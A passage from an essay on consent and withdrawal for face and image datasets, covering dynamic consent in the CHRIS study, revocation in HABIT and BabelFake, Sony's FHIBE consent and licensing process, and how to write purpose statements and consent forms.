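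### Ten years of dynamic consent in South Tyrol

Dynamic consent takes place on a website or app and continues after participants first agree. *Introducing dynamic consent for improved trust and privacy in research* describes how the researcher sends participants information about each new use, and they can agree, refuse or leave the study. A related proposal, meta consent, lets people decide in advance which kinds of research they want to be asked about each time and which they permit broadly.

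*Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) reports on the longest trial of dynamic consent. CHRIS, a health study in a rural district of northern Italy, recruited 13,393 adults between 2011 and 2018. Participants agreed to broad areas of research and chose among options for data sharing, further contact and what should happen to their samples after death. They could change these answers online or by telephone.

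Nearly 99% of participants let CHRIS share their coded data with other scientists through databases. By the end of 2018, only 22 people, about one in 600, had changed any answer. The most common change was about whether to hear about medical findings, and nine of the changes were about data sharing.

The low number could mean that people were content with their first choices, or that few went back to the website. Mascalzoni and colleagues, who run the study, expect more changes as it grows, but say they did not formally evaluate its outcomes. A 2014 survey found that participants valued the option to change their choices. The results also suggest that offering choices need not drive people away, since CHRIS had aimed for 10,000 participants.

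Dynamic consent excludes people who are uncomfortable with computers, and older CHRIS participants found the platform harder to use. The study offered printed information and telephone help, which reduced the problem but added work. Wiertz and Boldt expect a platform to be expensive to build and relatively cheap to maintain, so a platform makes most sense when many studies share it.

Non-response is a bigger problem for a face dataset. *Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform*, which describes a newer system from the Australian health programme ATHENA, reports that 75% of people who agreed to receive the platform logged on. Logging on once is easier than answering requests for years, so if the 1,000 volunteers behaved the same way, at least 250 would never respond to the age-estimation request.

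The creator would have to decide how to treat people who don't respond. If silence counts as refusal, the dataset loses a quarter of its people, and those who remain may be younger or more interested in technology, which would make the dataset less useful for measuring fairness. If silence counts as agreement, the people who don't respond have in effect given broad consent, whatever the platform is called. Refusal is the safer default for a new kind of use, because silence is poor evidence of permission.

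Bruns and Winkler object to study-by-study consent even when it works. They argue that researchers can use a website to keep people informed without asking permission for each study, and that more choices do not always mean more autonomy. They give the example of Melvin, who allows one study but refuses another, either because he is biased against women scientists or because he pressed the wrong button. They see no moral obligation to act on such a choice.

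The first point is sound, but the second would also count against other rights to refuse or withdraw. A photographer has to respect a person's refusal to be photographed, even if it is made on a whim or for a bad reason. Bruns and Winkler themselves let donors withdraw from broad consent at any time, and Melvin could use that right just as foolishly. A better reason to limit requests is that, as they observe, many biobank studies differ only in small details. A dataset creator could ask for broad consent to similar studies and contact people again only for a different kind of task, such as moving from detecting faces to identifying them.

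### A board or trust of participants

Andrews and colleagues recommend that creators of image datasets adopt dynamic consent or set up a steering board or charitable trust, made up of representative participants, to decide how others may use the data. They accept that either might be impractical, depending on the dataset's size. At a minimum, they want every person in a dataset to have a simple way to revoke consent.

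A board would solve some of the problems of silence and fatigue. Ten people could read the age-estimation proposal properly, question the laboratory and attach conditions, without requiring anything of the other 990. A board could also consider harm to outsiders. The Dalian students could not waive the claims of other Uyghurs, but a board of participants could have refused to let anyone use the students' portraits for ethnicity recognition.

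Boards need meetings and training, they delay decisions, and their members probably need to be paid. The main weakness is that a majority can approve a use that some of the people pictured hate. A board's approval counts as their consent only if they agreed at the start to let the board decide, and even then they should hear about the decision in time to leave. Boards can also become unrepresentative, since the people with time to serve may resemble each other.

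Some evidence suggests that people will delegate such decisions. In the Swedish study, 85.9% accepted that regional ethics committees could decide about uses of their blood samples. Those committees were official bodies, so the figure is weaker evidence that people would delegate to a board of volunteers.

### Why faces are harder than tissue

Biobanks can usually replace a donor's name with a code, and broad consent depends heavily on this protection. Genetic data can still identify a donor, but usually only when someone has other data to compare it with. A code protects the subject of a portrait much less, because a neighbour can recognise the face at once. A committee that approves a new use of face pictures is therefore nearly always approving a use of identifiable data.

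Copying makes oversight harder too. Caulfield and Murdoch recount that in 2010 a Texas health agency settled a lawsuit by agreeing to destroy more than 5 million blood samples it had taken from newborns without their parents' consent. The agency could do this because it had the samples, whereas copies of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M stayed in use after their creators withdrew them. Copies of digital genetic data can also stay in use after the original is withdrawn, which is why controlled access mattered so much to the Houston participants.

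Photographs also include people who never saw a consent form, and the volunteer's choices don't cover them. A tissue sample reveals something about the donor's relatives, but a street photograph can show a dozen strangers.

Creators often blur bystanders' faces, but Andrews and colleagues describe several problems with this. Researchers have recognised people with blurred faces from the rest of their bodies at rates better than chance. Pedestrian detection software has been less accurate for people with darker skin, so automatic blurring may protect them less. Face detection that maps a bystander's features could also violate the Illinois Act. Keeping other people out of the picture is simpler, and BabelFake, a 2026 video dataset, told volunteers to make sure that no other faces were visible.

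### Revocation in HABIT and BabelFake

Revocation ends permission for future use, but somebody then has to act on it. For a released dataset, the full process would have these steps:

1. The person remembers that they can withdraw and contacts the creator. Andrews and colleagues cite British guidance that people should also have a way to do this offline.
2. The creator finds every picture of that person, which requires a private record linking names to files.
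3. The creator deletes the pictures, including backups, and releases a new version of the dataset.
4. The creator tells everyone who has a copy.
5. Those users delete the pictures and anything made from them.
6. Developers deal with models that they have already trained.

For *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded 164 hours of video of people working beside a robot, so that robots could learn to hand over objects and avoid collisions. The participants were about ten employees, filmed during working hours, who signed a form explaining that anyone could redistribute the videos under an open licence. The company promised that refusing or withdrawing would not affect their jobs, but an employee might still hesitate to do either.

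The form permitted fully identifiable video, but the creators blurred the faces. They kept body shape, clothing and gestures because the robots need them. Colleagues could probably still recognise some of the ten people, so the right to withdraw remains important.

If an employee withdraws before release, the creators delete all video of that person, including backups. If the employee withdraws after release, the creators remove the video within fourteen business days from every copy of the dataset they control, leave it out of future releases and stop using it in their own training. The form warns that they can't recall copies that other people have downloaded, and the open licence lets those people keep sharing the videos. Since anyone can download HABIT, the creators may not know whom to tell about a withdrawal.

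In *BabelFake*, Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) designed a process that goes further. They paid 496 people in 45 countries to record themselves speaking, then used the recordings to make 379,582 deepfakes (videos with a false face, voice or mouth movements) for testing detection software. Under the consent form, only vetted researchers will receive the data. The main text mentions a "public release", but participants agreed to the terms in the form, and an appendix confirms that access will be controlled.

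When someone withdraws, the creators will remove the original recordings and every deepfake that uses the person's face or voice. There are about 765 deepfakes per participant, so this could be a lot of material. The creators will keep a list of approved users, notify them of the withdrawal and require them under the data-use agreement to delete the person's data. Numbered releases will let users check whether their copy is out of date.

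This is more than the consent form promised. The form told participants only that future releases would exclude them and that the creators could not guarantee to recall or change earlier copies. The process still depends on users' honesty, because the creators can't search a laboratory's computers. Someone who obtained a leaked copy also won't be on the list. A stricter design would keep the videos on the creators' own servers and let researchers run their software there, but this would mean more work for everyone.

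BabelFake's approach is the better of the two for identifiable faces. HABIT's is easier to defend for ten blurred people than it would be for 10,000 clear portraits, and its creators acknowledged the limit. Creators have to choose between the two approaches before release, because they can't add a list of users to a dataset that strangers have already downloaded.

### Models already trained

Neither withdrawal procedure covers models that somebody has already trained. HABIT's creators will remove a person's videos from their training material, which changes the next model but not the last one. Developers in 2026 have several ways to go further:

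- They can delete the model, as the FTC required Everalbum to do. This is certain to work on every copy the developer holds, but it also destroys what the model learned from everyone else.
- They can retrain it without the person's pictures. To limit the cost, a developer might collect withdrawals and apply them to the next planned version.
- They can adjust the existing model to weaken what it learned, a technique called machine unlearning. The 2025 method for making a model worse at finding chosen people is an example. It can reduce a particular risk, but poorer search results do not prove that the pictures have no remaining influence.
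- If the model identifies people by comparing faces with a stored collection, they can delete the person's entry from that collection. The system then has nothing to match the person with, even though the model itself is unchanged.

How much the leftover influence matters depends on the model. A robot that learned from an employee's gestures to stop before a collision poses little risk to that employee. An image generator that can reproduce a volunteer's face poses a much greater risk, so its developer has a stronger reason to pay for retraining.

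None of these methods works for a model that a stranger has downloaded, or one whose developer never recorded which pictures it used. Dataset creators can make withdrawal more likely to work by requiring users to keep such records and by stating in the data-use agreement what must happen to models after a withdrawal. They should also tell volunteers before taking any pictures that withdrawal may not affect existing models, because some people would refuse to take part if they knew.

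## Sony's FHIBE dataset and the consent form behind it

In November 2025 the research company Sony AI released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE (pronounced "Feebee"), a dataset of 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people. As far as Sony could tell, all of them had agreed to take part. Developers can use FHIBE to check whether a computer vision model makes more errors for some groups of people than for others. Few dataset creators have published as much about what their subjects read and signed, and what they can later withdraw.

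*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) compares FHIBE with 27 other datasets that researchers have used for fairness tests. Of those 27, only four mention consent and seven had been withdrawn by their creators. Alice Xiang, who led the project, calls this a "catch-22" in AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), because anyone who wanted to make a model more ethical by measuring its bias had to rely on badly sourced pictures. Jerone Andrews had published recommendations on consent for image datasets before working on FHIBE, so the project also tests whether they work in practice.

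Participants could send in pictures they already had, the earliest of which dates from May 2011. Some of these photographs have therefore changed purpose, like the Flickr portraits, but here the person in the picture chose the new purpose. The copyright holder also had to sign an agreement, so if a guest had wanted to submit one of Jordan's wedding pictures, both the guest and Jordan would have had to sign.

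### What recruits read and signed

Sony hired data vendors, companies that collect data from online crowdworkers, and specified what their invitations had to state. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, list eleven items. Six were practical: the invitation itself, the pictures and personal details wanted, the type of camera, the need to be an adult and sign a form, the pay range, and whom to contact. The other five matter more for consent:

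- The goal was to build a large set of labelled pictures that would help AI systems perform more fairly and ethically for diverse people.
- Sony would share the pictures, demographic details and labels publicly, to develop and evaluate AI software.
- Sony would not publish names or email addresses.
- Users of the dataset would have to agree not to re-identify anyone.
- Someone might misuse the pictures, for example for catfishing (posing as another person online), deepfakes, or commercial or political activities.

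Everyone recognisable in a picture then had to sign a consent form, and received a copy. As Hutiri and Hoag summarise it, people agreed to let their facial, body and biometric data be shared, used for the dataset's stated purposes, and transferred to countries with weaker data protection. They also accepted that withdrawing later would not affect anything others had already made from the data.

FERET's volunteers in the 1990s learned much less than FHIBE's participants did. The warning about misuse in FHIBE's consent form is especially valuable, but it does not permit anyone to make deepfakes of the participants.

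Participants also supplied most of the labels themselves, including their pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, so they knew what the dataset would record about them. Sony asked for pronouns because people usually disclose them more readily than their gender identity or sex. It published disability, pregnancy, height, weight and country of residence only as totals. But the supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025) lists each person's nationality and the country where each picture was taken among the available labels, with no such restriction, and for many people these would reveal their country of residence.

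### The English test, the pay and the ethics review

All the project's documents were in English, so vendors had to test recruits' English first. Recruits had to answer at least two of three multiple-choice questions correctly and could try twice. In Xiang and colleagues' example, the recruit picks the word closest to "significant" from "unimportant", "important" and "trivial". If every question had three options, someone guessing at random would have about a 26% chance of passing with one attempt and about 45% with two.

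Most recruits no doubt knew far more English than that, but the test measured their vocabulary, not their understanding of the form. Many biobank participants could not say who would receive their data, which a vocabulary question would not have revealed. Sony could have asked three questions about the form, such as whether a company may use the pictures and whether Sony can recover copies others have downloaded.

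Sony also told vendors not to reward people for recruiting others, and to give only technical help with signing up. It wanted to keep recruits from feeling rushed or pressured while they read the form. This is a sensible precaution, but a recruit who didn't understand a sentence could only write to the contact address for help.

Vendors had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time, and the median payment to image subjects was 12 times that. Since 71.5% of the pictures came from lower-middle-income economies, such pay might persuade people to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. But the sums were modest. Sony's average cost was $10.75 per picture and nobody could submit more than ten, so a participant at the average rate would have earned at most about $108, minus whatever the vendor kept. Participants also keep the money if they withdraw, so they can protect their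 privacy without losing pay.

WCG, an outside organisation that reviews research on people, approved the project before collection began in April 2023. Sony's lawyers, its AI ethics office and outside lawyers carried out further reviews, including a privacy impact assessment. Hutiri and Hoag report that the collection posed no more than minimal risk, and compare the likelihood of harm to that of posting pictures on social media.

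That comparison understates the risk. A holiday picture on social media doesn't usually come with a file giving the person's age, ancestry, nationality and skin tone in a standard format. Hutiri and Hoag themselves mention that published pronouns could expose someone to discrimination in some places. "Low risk" may still be right for most participants, but someone in a country hostile to gender minorities had more to consider than the comparison suggests, although they could answer "prefer not to say".

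### The places Sony left out

Vendors could not recruit residents of California, Illinois, Texas, Washington, mainland China or countries under US sanctions. Hutiri and Hoag give no reason, but sanctions can make it illegal to pay people, and China restricts the transfer of personal data abroad. All four states have privacy or biometric data laws that could expose a company to claims, and the Illinois law is the best known.

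Sony had reason to avoid Illinois even with signed consent forms. The forms address the main complaint against IBM there, which was that it had no releases, but they do not satisfy all of the Illinois Act. Sony may keep a participant's data for up to 20 years, which could easily exceed the Act's deadline for destroying biometric data, and the ban on profiting from such data applies even with consent. FHIBE records the positions of people's eyes, nose and mouth, which a plaintiff might call a scan of face geometry. Sony might well win that argument, but if it lost, it could owe fixed damages to each person.

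Sony designed the form to comply with the GDPR, a strict privacy law, and included people in the European Union, which Xiang and colleagues believe is a first for a public dataset of this kind. The GDPR recognises explicit consent that people can withdraw, and it sets no fixed payment per person. The exclusion therefore suggests that asking permission removes much, but not all, of the legal risk of a face dataset, and that the remaining risk depends heavily on who can sue and for how much.

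More than a quarter of Americans live in the four states. Sony lost little by excluding their residents, because only 6% of FHIBE's pictures come from North America. But if every dataset creator who asks for consent did the same, these residents would appear only in scraped datasets.

### Whether the right person signed

A valid consent form protects the person in a picture only if that person signed it. Sony collected 28,703 pictures and rejected 5,855 of them, about a fifth, because of problems with the consent or copyright forms. It later removed another 3,848 pictures of 1,718 people because the sender might not have been the person shown. A reverse image search found only 321 of these. Reviewers found the rest largely by looking for suspicious patterns, such as a landmark that did not match the stated location.

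At that point 2,017 people remained. One of Sony's quality specialists had developed a way to search for pictures online by their location, and the team used it to check a random sample of 400 people. The team found 14 people's pictures on the web (3.5%, plus or minus 1.7 percentage points) and removed those people. At the same rate, about 57 of the 1,617 people outside the sample would also have had pictures online.

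Some of these 57 cases probably don't involve stolen identities, because people can submit pictures that they have also posted online. But the search could not detect someone who submitted a friend's private photographs, so the number of people who never agreed could also be higher than 57.

Xiang and colleagues suspect that their ethical choices encouraged fraud. Fair pay made cheating more worthwhile, and vendors offered more for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people. Accepting old pictures also made fraud harder to detect than taking new ones in a studio would have. Xiang and colleagues present the right to withdraw as one remedy, but a person whose picture someone else submitted is unlikely to have heard of FHIBE. Vendors could instead have asked each participant for a live selfie, compared it with the submitted pictures and then deleted it. This would have added another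 use of each person's face, but one that recruits could easily understand.

People in the background had not signed the consent form, so Sony removed them, filled the gaps with an image generator, and checked each picture by hand. This protects bystanders better than blurring their faces. The generator was a version of Stable Diffusion, which its developers had trained on pictures from LAION-5B, so even this privacy measure depended on scraped photographs.

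### Permitted and forbidden uses

Companies and researchers may use FHIBE to evaluate AI systems, including commercial ones. They may not train models on it, except to develop methods that detect or reduce bias. They may add their own labels but may not redistribute the pictures or make derivatives of them, which should prevent a chain of derived datasets like the one from YFCC100M to MegaFace and DiveFace.

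Users also may not try to re-identify anyone, or infer sensitive traits such as ethnicity, religion or political opinion. They may not use FHIBE even to test certain systems, including those for emotion recognition, judging character from faces, law enforcement or detecting suspicious behaviour. This ban also covers some high-risk systems in education, employment, immigration and the law.

These rules give fairly clear answers for the five later uses of the studio volunteer's pictures:

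| Later use | Under FHIBE's rules |
|---|---|
| Measuring errors by skin tone | Allowed, as this is the dataset's main purpose |
| Phone unlocking | The phone maker may test its software for bias but not train it |
| Police identification | Forbidden, even as a test |
| Ethnicity labels | Participants gave their own ancestry; users may not infer ethnicity |
| Image generator | No training, but testing image editing for bias is allowed |

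The exception for reducing bias is the least clear of the rules. A company that trains its face recognition model on FHIBE could argue that more varied faces make the model fairer, much as IBM argued for Diversity in Faces. Hutiri and Hoag say the exception covers the "explicit development of tools" for fairness, which suggests a narrower reading. A product that happens to become fairer through training is not such a tool. The terms would be safer if they gave one example of a permitted use and one of a prohibited use.

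The ban on inferring sensitive traits, by contrast, would prohibit some of Sony's own tests if taken literally. Xiang and colleagues had CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, choose a gender description for each person. They also asked BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, what each person's job was and what the person had been convicted of. The answers about jobs included "prostitute", "drug dealer" and "thief", and some groups received such answers more often than others.

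FHIBE exists to expose stereotypes like these, so the tests are within what participants agreed to. Manson's point about the Scottish syringe applies here, since people who permit fairness testing don't have to approve each question a tester asks. But some participants might be upset to learn that a model had labelled them a thief, and one sentence in the invitation could have prepared them for it.

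The consent of FHIBE's participants also covers only the test, so it can't make up for missing consent from the people whose photos were used to train the models being tested. Xiang and colleagues tested three face verification models, two of them trained on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. Researchers have to test the models that people use, but a company could advertise good FHIBE results for a product it trained on scraped faces.

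### "Develop and evaluate" as a limit on consent

The invitation's wording was broader than the terms of use. Recruits read that Sony would share their pictures to "develop and evaluate" AI software, and most people would take "develop" to cover every part of making it. A recruit could reasonably have expected companies to train models on the pictures, which the terms forbid. A specialist can reconcile the two texts, because finding and fixing a model's errors is part of developing it, but crowdworkers had no reason to know this.

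The invitation could seem too narrow because it mentioned commercial activities as a possible misuse, yet companies may use FHIBE to test products they sell. Someone who read only the invitation might have thought they were helping non-commercial research.

The signed form is better evidence of what people permitted than the message that recruited them. According to Hutiri and Hoag, signers agreed to the purposes in the datasheet's section on motivation. That section limits FHIBE to evaluation and work on bias, and it covers commercial software. If the form spelled this out, participants would have understood that the narrower limit was the one that applied, and a company that trained an ordinary face detector on their pictures would exceed their consent as well as break the terms.

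If the form only repeated "develop and evaluate", the case is closer to the scientist who prints eleven JAFFE pictures instead of ten. The company would break Sony's terms, but participants might have no complaint of their own, at least if the detector served the stated goal of fairness. Training a model to target advertisements would fall outside the consent on either wording, because it would not serve that goal.

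The difference matters most if Sony ever wants to relax the licence terms, because it can't change what people agreed to in 2023. On the narrower reading, Sony would have to ask participants again before allowing general training, while on the broader one it could argue that they had already agreed. The narrower reading is better because Sony wrote both texts and could easily have used the same words in each, and because any participant who looked up the dataset after its release would have found the stricter rules and had good reason to rely on them.

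### Withdrawing from the dataset

Participants can withdraw at any time, wherever they live, and can ask Sony to delete all or only some of their data. Hutiri and Hoag describe the process in the datasheet, which they last updated two months before the release, so it is a plan and not a record of how withdrawals have gone:

1. The person contacts Sony by email, through the FHIBE website or in some other way.
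2. Sony verifies who they are and confirms the request.
3. Within 30 days, Sony removes the pictures and labels and publishes a new version of the dataset.
4. Sony emails every user with an instruction to delete the old version, which the terms of use oblige them to do.

Where possible, Sony replaces withdrawn pictures with those of someone of similar age, pronouns and ancestry. In Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025), Xiang calls FHIBE a "living dataset" and says diversity and stability matter too. Changing the dataset conflicts to some extent with keeping it stable, because researchers compare models by testing them on the same pictures. Once some pictures have changed and everyone has deleted the old version, nobody can exactly repeat an earlier test. In a dataset of this size, though, one withdrawal should make little difference to the results.

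Withdrawal does not affect publications, software or other technology already derived from the data. This would be a serious weakness in a training set, but FHIBE's users mostly produce error rates, which contain no information about any one participant. The ban on training therefore makes withdrawal much more effective, except where developers have used the pictures to train tools for reducing bias.

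To send its emails, Sony needs to know who has the data. Sony AI's *Privacy Policy*, dated November 2025, covers the collection of each user's name, email address, organisation and intended use. Sony keeps this information while the user has an account or stays in touch, and normally for up to two years afterwards. Participants' pictures can stay in the dataset for much longer, so a user who closes an account and wrongly keeps a copy could drop out of Sony's records and then not hear about later withdrawals.

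Sony also does not track what users do with the pictures on their own computers. Someone can enter "fairness research" on the form and train a product instead. Monitoring users' computers would be intrusive and probably impossible, but Sony could keep the pictures on its own servers and have developers submit their models for scoring. Developers would lose the chance to examine the pictures their model got wrong, and some companies would refuse to hand over a model. But this would be far safer for participants than a rule Sony can't check.

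### The first year after release

In December 2025 Xiang told AIhub that several teams within Sony were already using FHIBE to test their models, and that many institutions had downloaded it. Xiang gave no figures, and a download does not prove that anyone ran a test. Sony staff also wrote the paper, the datasheet and the launch announcement. They knew the process best but also had an interest in presenting it well, as Lyons did with JAFFE. Interviews with a few dozen participants about what they thought they had signed would be a useful independent check.

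In October 2026 Sony moved FHIBE from its own site to Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform. In its *Website Terms of Use* (2026), Sony ended the licence of everyone who had downloaded the dataset from its site and told them to delete all their copies. They can get it again from Mozilla under a new licence.

This recall is much clearer than those of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, because people who look for FHIBE find an instruction to delete old copies and a link to the current version. It still depends on users' honesty. Participants had agreed to public sharing, so a change of distributor probably needs no new consent, provided the new licence allows nothing they did not agree to. Sony's ability to contact users now depends partly on Mozilla, which may pass on information about who downloads the data.

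### Casual Conversations and Dollar Street

Before FHIBE, Meta released two fairness datasets, both called Casual Conversations, for which it had asked people's consent. They consist of videos of people facing the camera, mostly indoors. The first has 45,186 videos of 3,011 people in five US cities, and the second has 26,467 videos of 5,567 people in seven countries. Like FHIBE, they are meant for testing models for bias, but they have less variety in poses and backgrounds, and they lack the outlines of bodies and faces that developers need for many tests.

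Xiang and colleagues accept that people consented to the second dataset but write that its creators give no details of how. This criticism comes from a rival project and concerns documentation. Casual Conversations got full marks in Mittal and colleagues' audit, so Meta's participants may have had rights much like those of Sony's participants. An outsider can read Sony's eleven items and see that "develop" was a poor choice of word, but would need the same kind of detail about Meta's process to judge what its participants permitted.

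The two companies also treated sensitive details differently. Meta's second dataset lists disability status among participants' self-reported details, whereas Sony collected it but published only totals. Meta's choice would help developers find out whether a model fails disabled people, which FHIBE's users can't do from its labels, but Sony's protects participants better. Either can be acceptable if participants know which one they are agreeing to.

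Dollar Street, another dataset in Xiang and colleagues' comparison, shows that good records of consent are not enough. Its creators explained how they obtained consent but did not give AI development as a purpose of the collection. Researchers have used it for fairness tests, although the records show that the people photographed agreed to a different use.

### The cost, and whether the method can scale

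Sony paid nearly $308,500 to collect the pictures, and about $450,000 more for quality checks, legal services and a data platform. The total is roughly $74 per picture in the finished dataset, or $383 per person. These figures exclude the time of 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on the project at least part-time over two to three years.

An obvious objection to this method is that it is too expensive for building a training set. Collection alone cost about $30 per released picture. At that rate, a dataset the size of MS-Celeb-1M, with ten million pictures, would cost around $300 million, and one the size of LAION-5B about $150 billion. Pictures taken on request are also less varied, since participants tend to stand close to the camera in the middle of the frame. Models often did better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets, so a model that passes on FHIBE may still fail on pictures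 of a crowded street.

Xiang and colleagues concede that collecting data with consent is still expensive at the scale leading models need, and they call for research into cheaper methods. In an interview with AIhub, Xiang describes FHIBE as a proof of concept that others can more easily copy and enlarge. Xiang also hopes that developers will learn to train on smaller datasets while dataset creators learn to collect larger ones ethically, so the two can "meet in the middle".

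The first part of this reply is stronger than the second. Sony released only 36% of the pictures it collected, so a project that rejected fewer could bring the collection cost per released picture down from $30 to much closer to the $10.75 that Sony paid for each submission. Lawyers and software would also cost less per picture in a larger dataset. But even at $10.75 each, five billion pictures would cost more than $50 billion, and training with far fewer is still only a hope. For the largest general-purpose models, the objection is correct for now.

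The objection that asking for consent is too expensive has little force for smaller datasets. A test set needs thousands of pictures rather than billions, and a large company can afford $74 for each. Collecting a specialised training set of 100,000 pictures at FHIBE's rate would cost about $3 million, which is a lot for a university but not for a company with a product to sell. Where asking is too expensive, the creator may have another justification for using the pictures, but the expense does not mean that the people in them agreed.

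## How to write a purpose statement for the people photographed

Sony invited people to help "develop and evaluate" AI software, then released their pictures under terms that forbade most training. Comparing the two texts before recruiting began could have exposed the mismatch, and changing a word could have fixed it. A purpose statement written before collection makes that comparison possible. Andrews and colleagues want it to state why the creator is collecting the pictures, what the dataset should contain, which uses are permitted and who the intended users are.

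They also suggest that other researchers review the statement, as they do with registered reports. For a registered report, researchers send a journal their question and methods before they gather any data, and the journal can accept the study at that stage. Over 300 journals offer this. A conference that did the same for datasets would accept or reject the proposal before anyone took a picture. Before spending money on asking for consent, creators would know whether they could publish, and reviewers could object to a vague purpose while it was easy to change. The review would also leave a dated copy of the statement, so nobody could change it unnoticed.

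Reviewers of this kind know what "face recognition" covers, so they may not notice a phrase that a volunteer would misread. Creators should also show the draft to a few people like those they plan to photograph and ask what they think it allows.

### Writing for users and writing for subjects

The questionnaire in *Datasheets for Datasets* overlaps with a purpose statement, but it is mainly for people who create or use datasets. The paper suggests that the individuals in the data may find it valuable too. Creators should read all the questions before collecting anything, then answer them in stages, describing the contents once collection is complete and the distribution plans shortly before release.

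Several questions in a datasheet would help the people photographed indirectly. The dataset's creators give the exact language to which people consented and say whether those people can revoke their consent "for certain uses", so a phone maker that read the answers would not have to guess what the volunteers had signed. But a datasheet can only record consent that people have already given. Creators also list tasks that the dataset should not be used for, and a volunteer who signed two years earlier may never have seen that list. The list may not reflect consent anyway, since a creator might advise against a task only because the dataset has too few older people.

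When a draft of the questionnaire was tested with product teams at two technology companies, the teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions if these had their own section, so the questions were spread through the rest of the questionnaire. In a purpose statement, limits on use likewise belong beside the description of the pictures, where a busy reader will see them.

The four topics that Andrews and colleagues propose come closer to what a subject needs, but they leave out how long the permission lasts, what happens when somebody proposes a new use, and what withdrawal can't undo. Andrews and colleagues raise withdrawal in a separate checklist on consent. The topic of intended users also reflects the creator's point of view, whereas a subject may care more about who will be refused the pictures. A creator could write one statement for both subjects and specialists, as long as it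 is in plain language that subjects can follow.

### Two consent forms compared

The *Participant Information and Consent Form* from Hochschule Darmstadt, a German university, is for volunteers contributing to DAST, a dataset the university is building. The volunteers sit at a machine that simulates a passport application while an instrument measures their skin tone. The main aim is to make face software work equally well for people of different ages, genders and skin tones. Darmstadt shares an internal version of the dataset with a Norwegian university and the German company secunet. Any researcher who signs a licence agreement can have the external version.

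The form opens with a wider purpose, "research and development" to improve the accuracy of biometric algorithms. One example is detecting morphing attacks, in which somebody blends two faces into one passport photo that both people can use. Testing these detectors normally requires blended faces, so a volunteer's face could end up mixed with a stranger's. Volunteers who had never heard of morphing would be unlikely to work this out from the form.

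The form's limits on use are unclear in places. Just above the signature, it restricts the internal version to research and scientific publication, but the matching line for the external version states no purpose. The licence is supposed to keep outside researchers within the university's own scope, but a volunteer would have to read the licence to understand this. The university may also publish volunteers' faces worldwide if they explicitly agree, yet the form has no separate place to accept or refuse this. The form is also inconsistent about the labels, since the age and gender records stay with the pictures in one paragraph and are kept apart in another.

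The Darmstadt form is more precise about time. The project should finish by the end of 2027, and the partners may keep the internal data for up to ten years after that. The form sets no end date for the external copies. It states that if a volunteer withdraws, "all data collected from them will be deleted permanently". The university can delete its own files, but it can't recall a printed journal or search a licensee's computer.

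The University of Pennsylvania's *Disguised Faces Database Consent Form*, which an ethics board approved in June 2012, has a narrower purpose. Volunteers earned $10 for posing in sunglasses, false moustaches, masks and other disguises. The researchers wanted to know which disguises worked best and which recognition software was best at identifying people wearing them. They promised to share the pictures only with outside researchers who would not redistribute or publish them, and whose use would be "at least as restrictive as our own".

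This form also handles publication better. The researchers promised to use their own faces as examples and not to publish volunteers' pictures anywhere. Volunteers willing to have their pictures published could sign the separate form described earlier. The researchers also warned volunteers that a leak could identify them and told them not to sign if this made them uncomfortable. However, the form has no end date or instructions for withdrawing after the session.

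Applied to the five later uses of the studio volunteer's pictures, the two forms give these results:

| Later use | Darmstadt form | Pennsylvania form |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring errors by skin tone | Covered: this is the main purpose | Probably covered, as work to improve face recognition |
| Phone unlocking | Unclear: "research and development" could include it | Unclear: only "researchers" may have the pictures, but some work for companies |
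| Police identification | Unclear: the form mentions security and border checks, but not the police | Unclear: seeing through disguises would help the police, but the form doesn't mention them |
| Ethnicity labels | Probably outside: volunteers agree to records of age, gender and skin tone | Partly covered: volunteers state their race, but researchers may not publish it for any individual |
| Image generator | Outside, except perhaps for making blended faces | Outside: it has nothing to do with disguises |

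Neither university expressly forbids any of the five uses, so most of these answers are inferences. The forms also don't mention training or selling models. On Dougherty's account, higher stakes call for better evidence, so the police contractor could not rely on either form. But the contractor could still argue otherwise, and the volunteer would probably not be there to reply.

### What a statement should settle

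The gaps in these forms, and the disputes over earlier datasets, suggest what a volunteer needs to be told:

- The permitted tasks, described by what the software does. "Face recognition" can mean checking one person's identity or searching for someone in a crowd.
- The forbidden tasks, especially any that a reader might think were included. If the police may not use the pictures, the statement should mention the police.
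- Who can get the pictures, and whether they may pass them on. "Researchers" is too vague, because companies and armies employ researchers.
- Whether users may train models on the pictures, and whether they may then share or sell those models. Someone might accept the training but not the sale.
- Which labels accompany the pictures, and whether users may add more. Marking where the eyes are is harmless in most cases, while guessing a person's religion is not.
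- Whether anyone may publish or exhibit the pictures, and where. JAFFE's volunteers had reason to expect journals, but not a gallery.
- An end date that applies to every copy.
- What the creator will do if somebody proposes a new use, and how the creator will interpret silence.
- What withdrawal can't undo, such as published results and models that somebody has already trained.

Creators may find some of these questions hard to answer before they start. If they can't decide whether companies may train on the pictures, for example, they aren't ready to ask volunteers to agree.

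### How much readers understand

Nearly all the evidence on how well people understand consent forms comes from medical research. A consent form for photographs has fewer physical risks to explain, so it may be easier to follow, but people still have to understand who will use their data and why.

A shorter consent form saves people time, but it doesn't necessarily improve their understanding. In *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 154 clinics in an HIV treatment study to use a form of either 5,927 or 1,821 words, then surveyed 4,229 people who had signed. Of those who received the long form, 82% knew that researchers would allocate the treatments by chance, compared with 80.2% of those who received the short one. Overall scores did not differ significantly either.

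Simpler wording may do more. Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, asked 334 people to imagine joining a stroke study and gave each of them one of three forms:

| Form | Words | US school grade needed to read it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, 21 pages | 7,080 | 10.7 | 65.7% |
| Medium, 14 pages | 3,941 | 6.0 | 79.3% |
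| Short, 3 pages | 1,376 | 5.3 | 69.3% |

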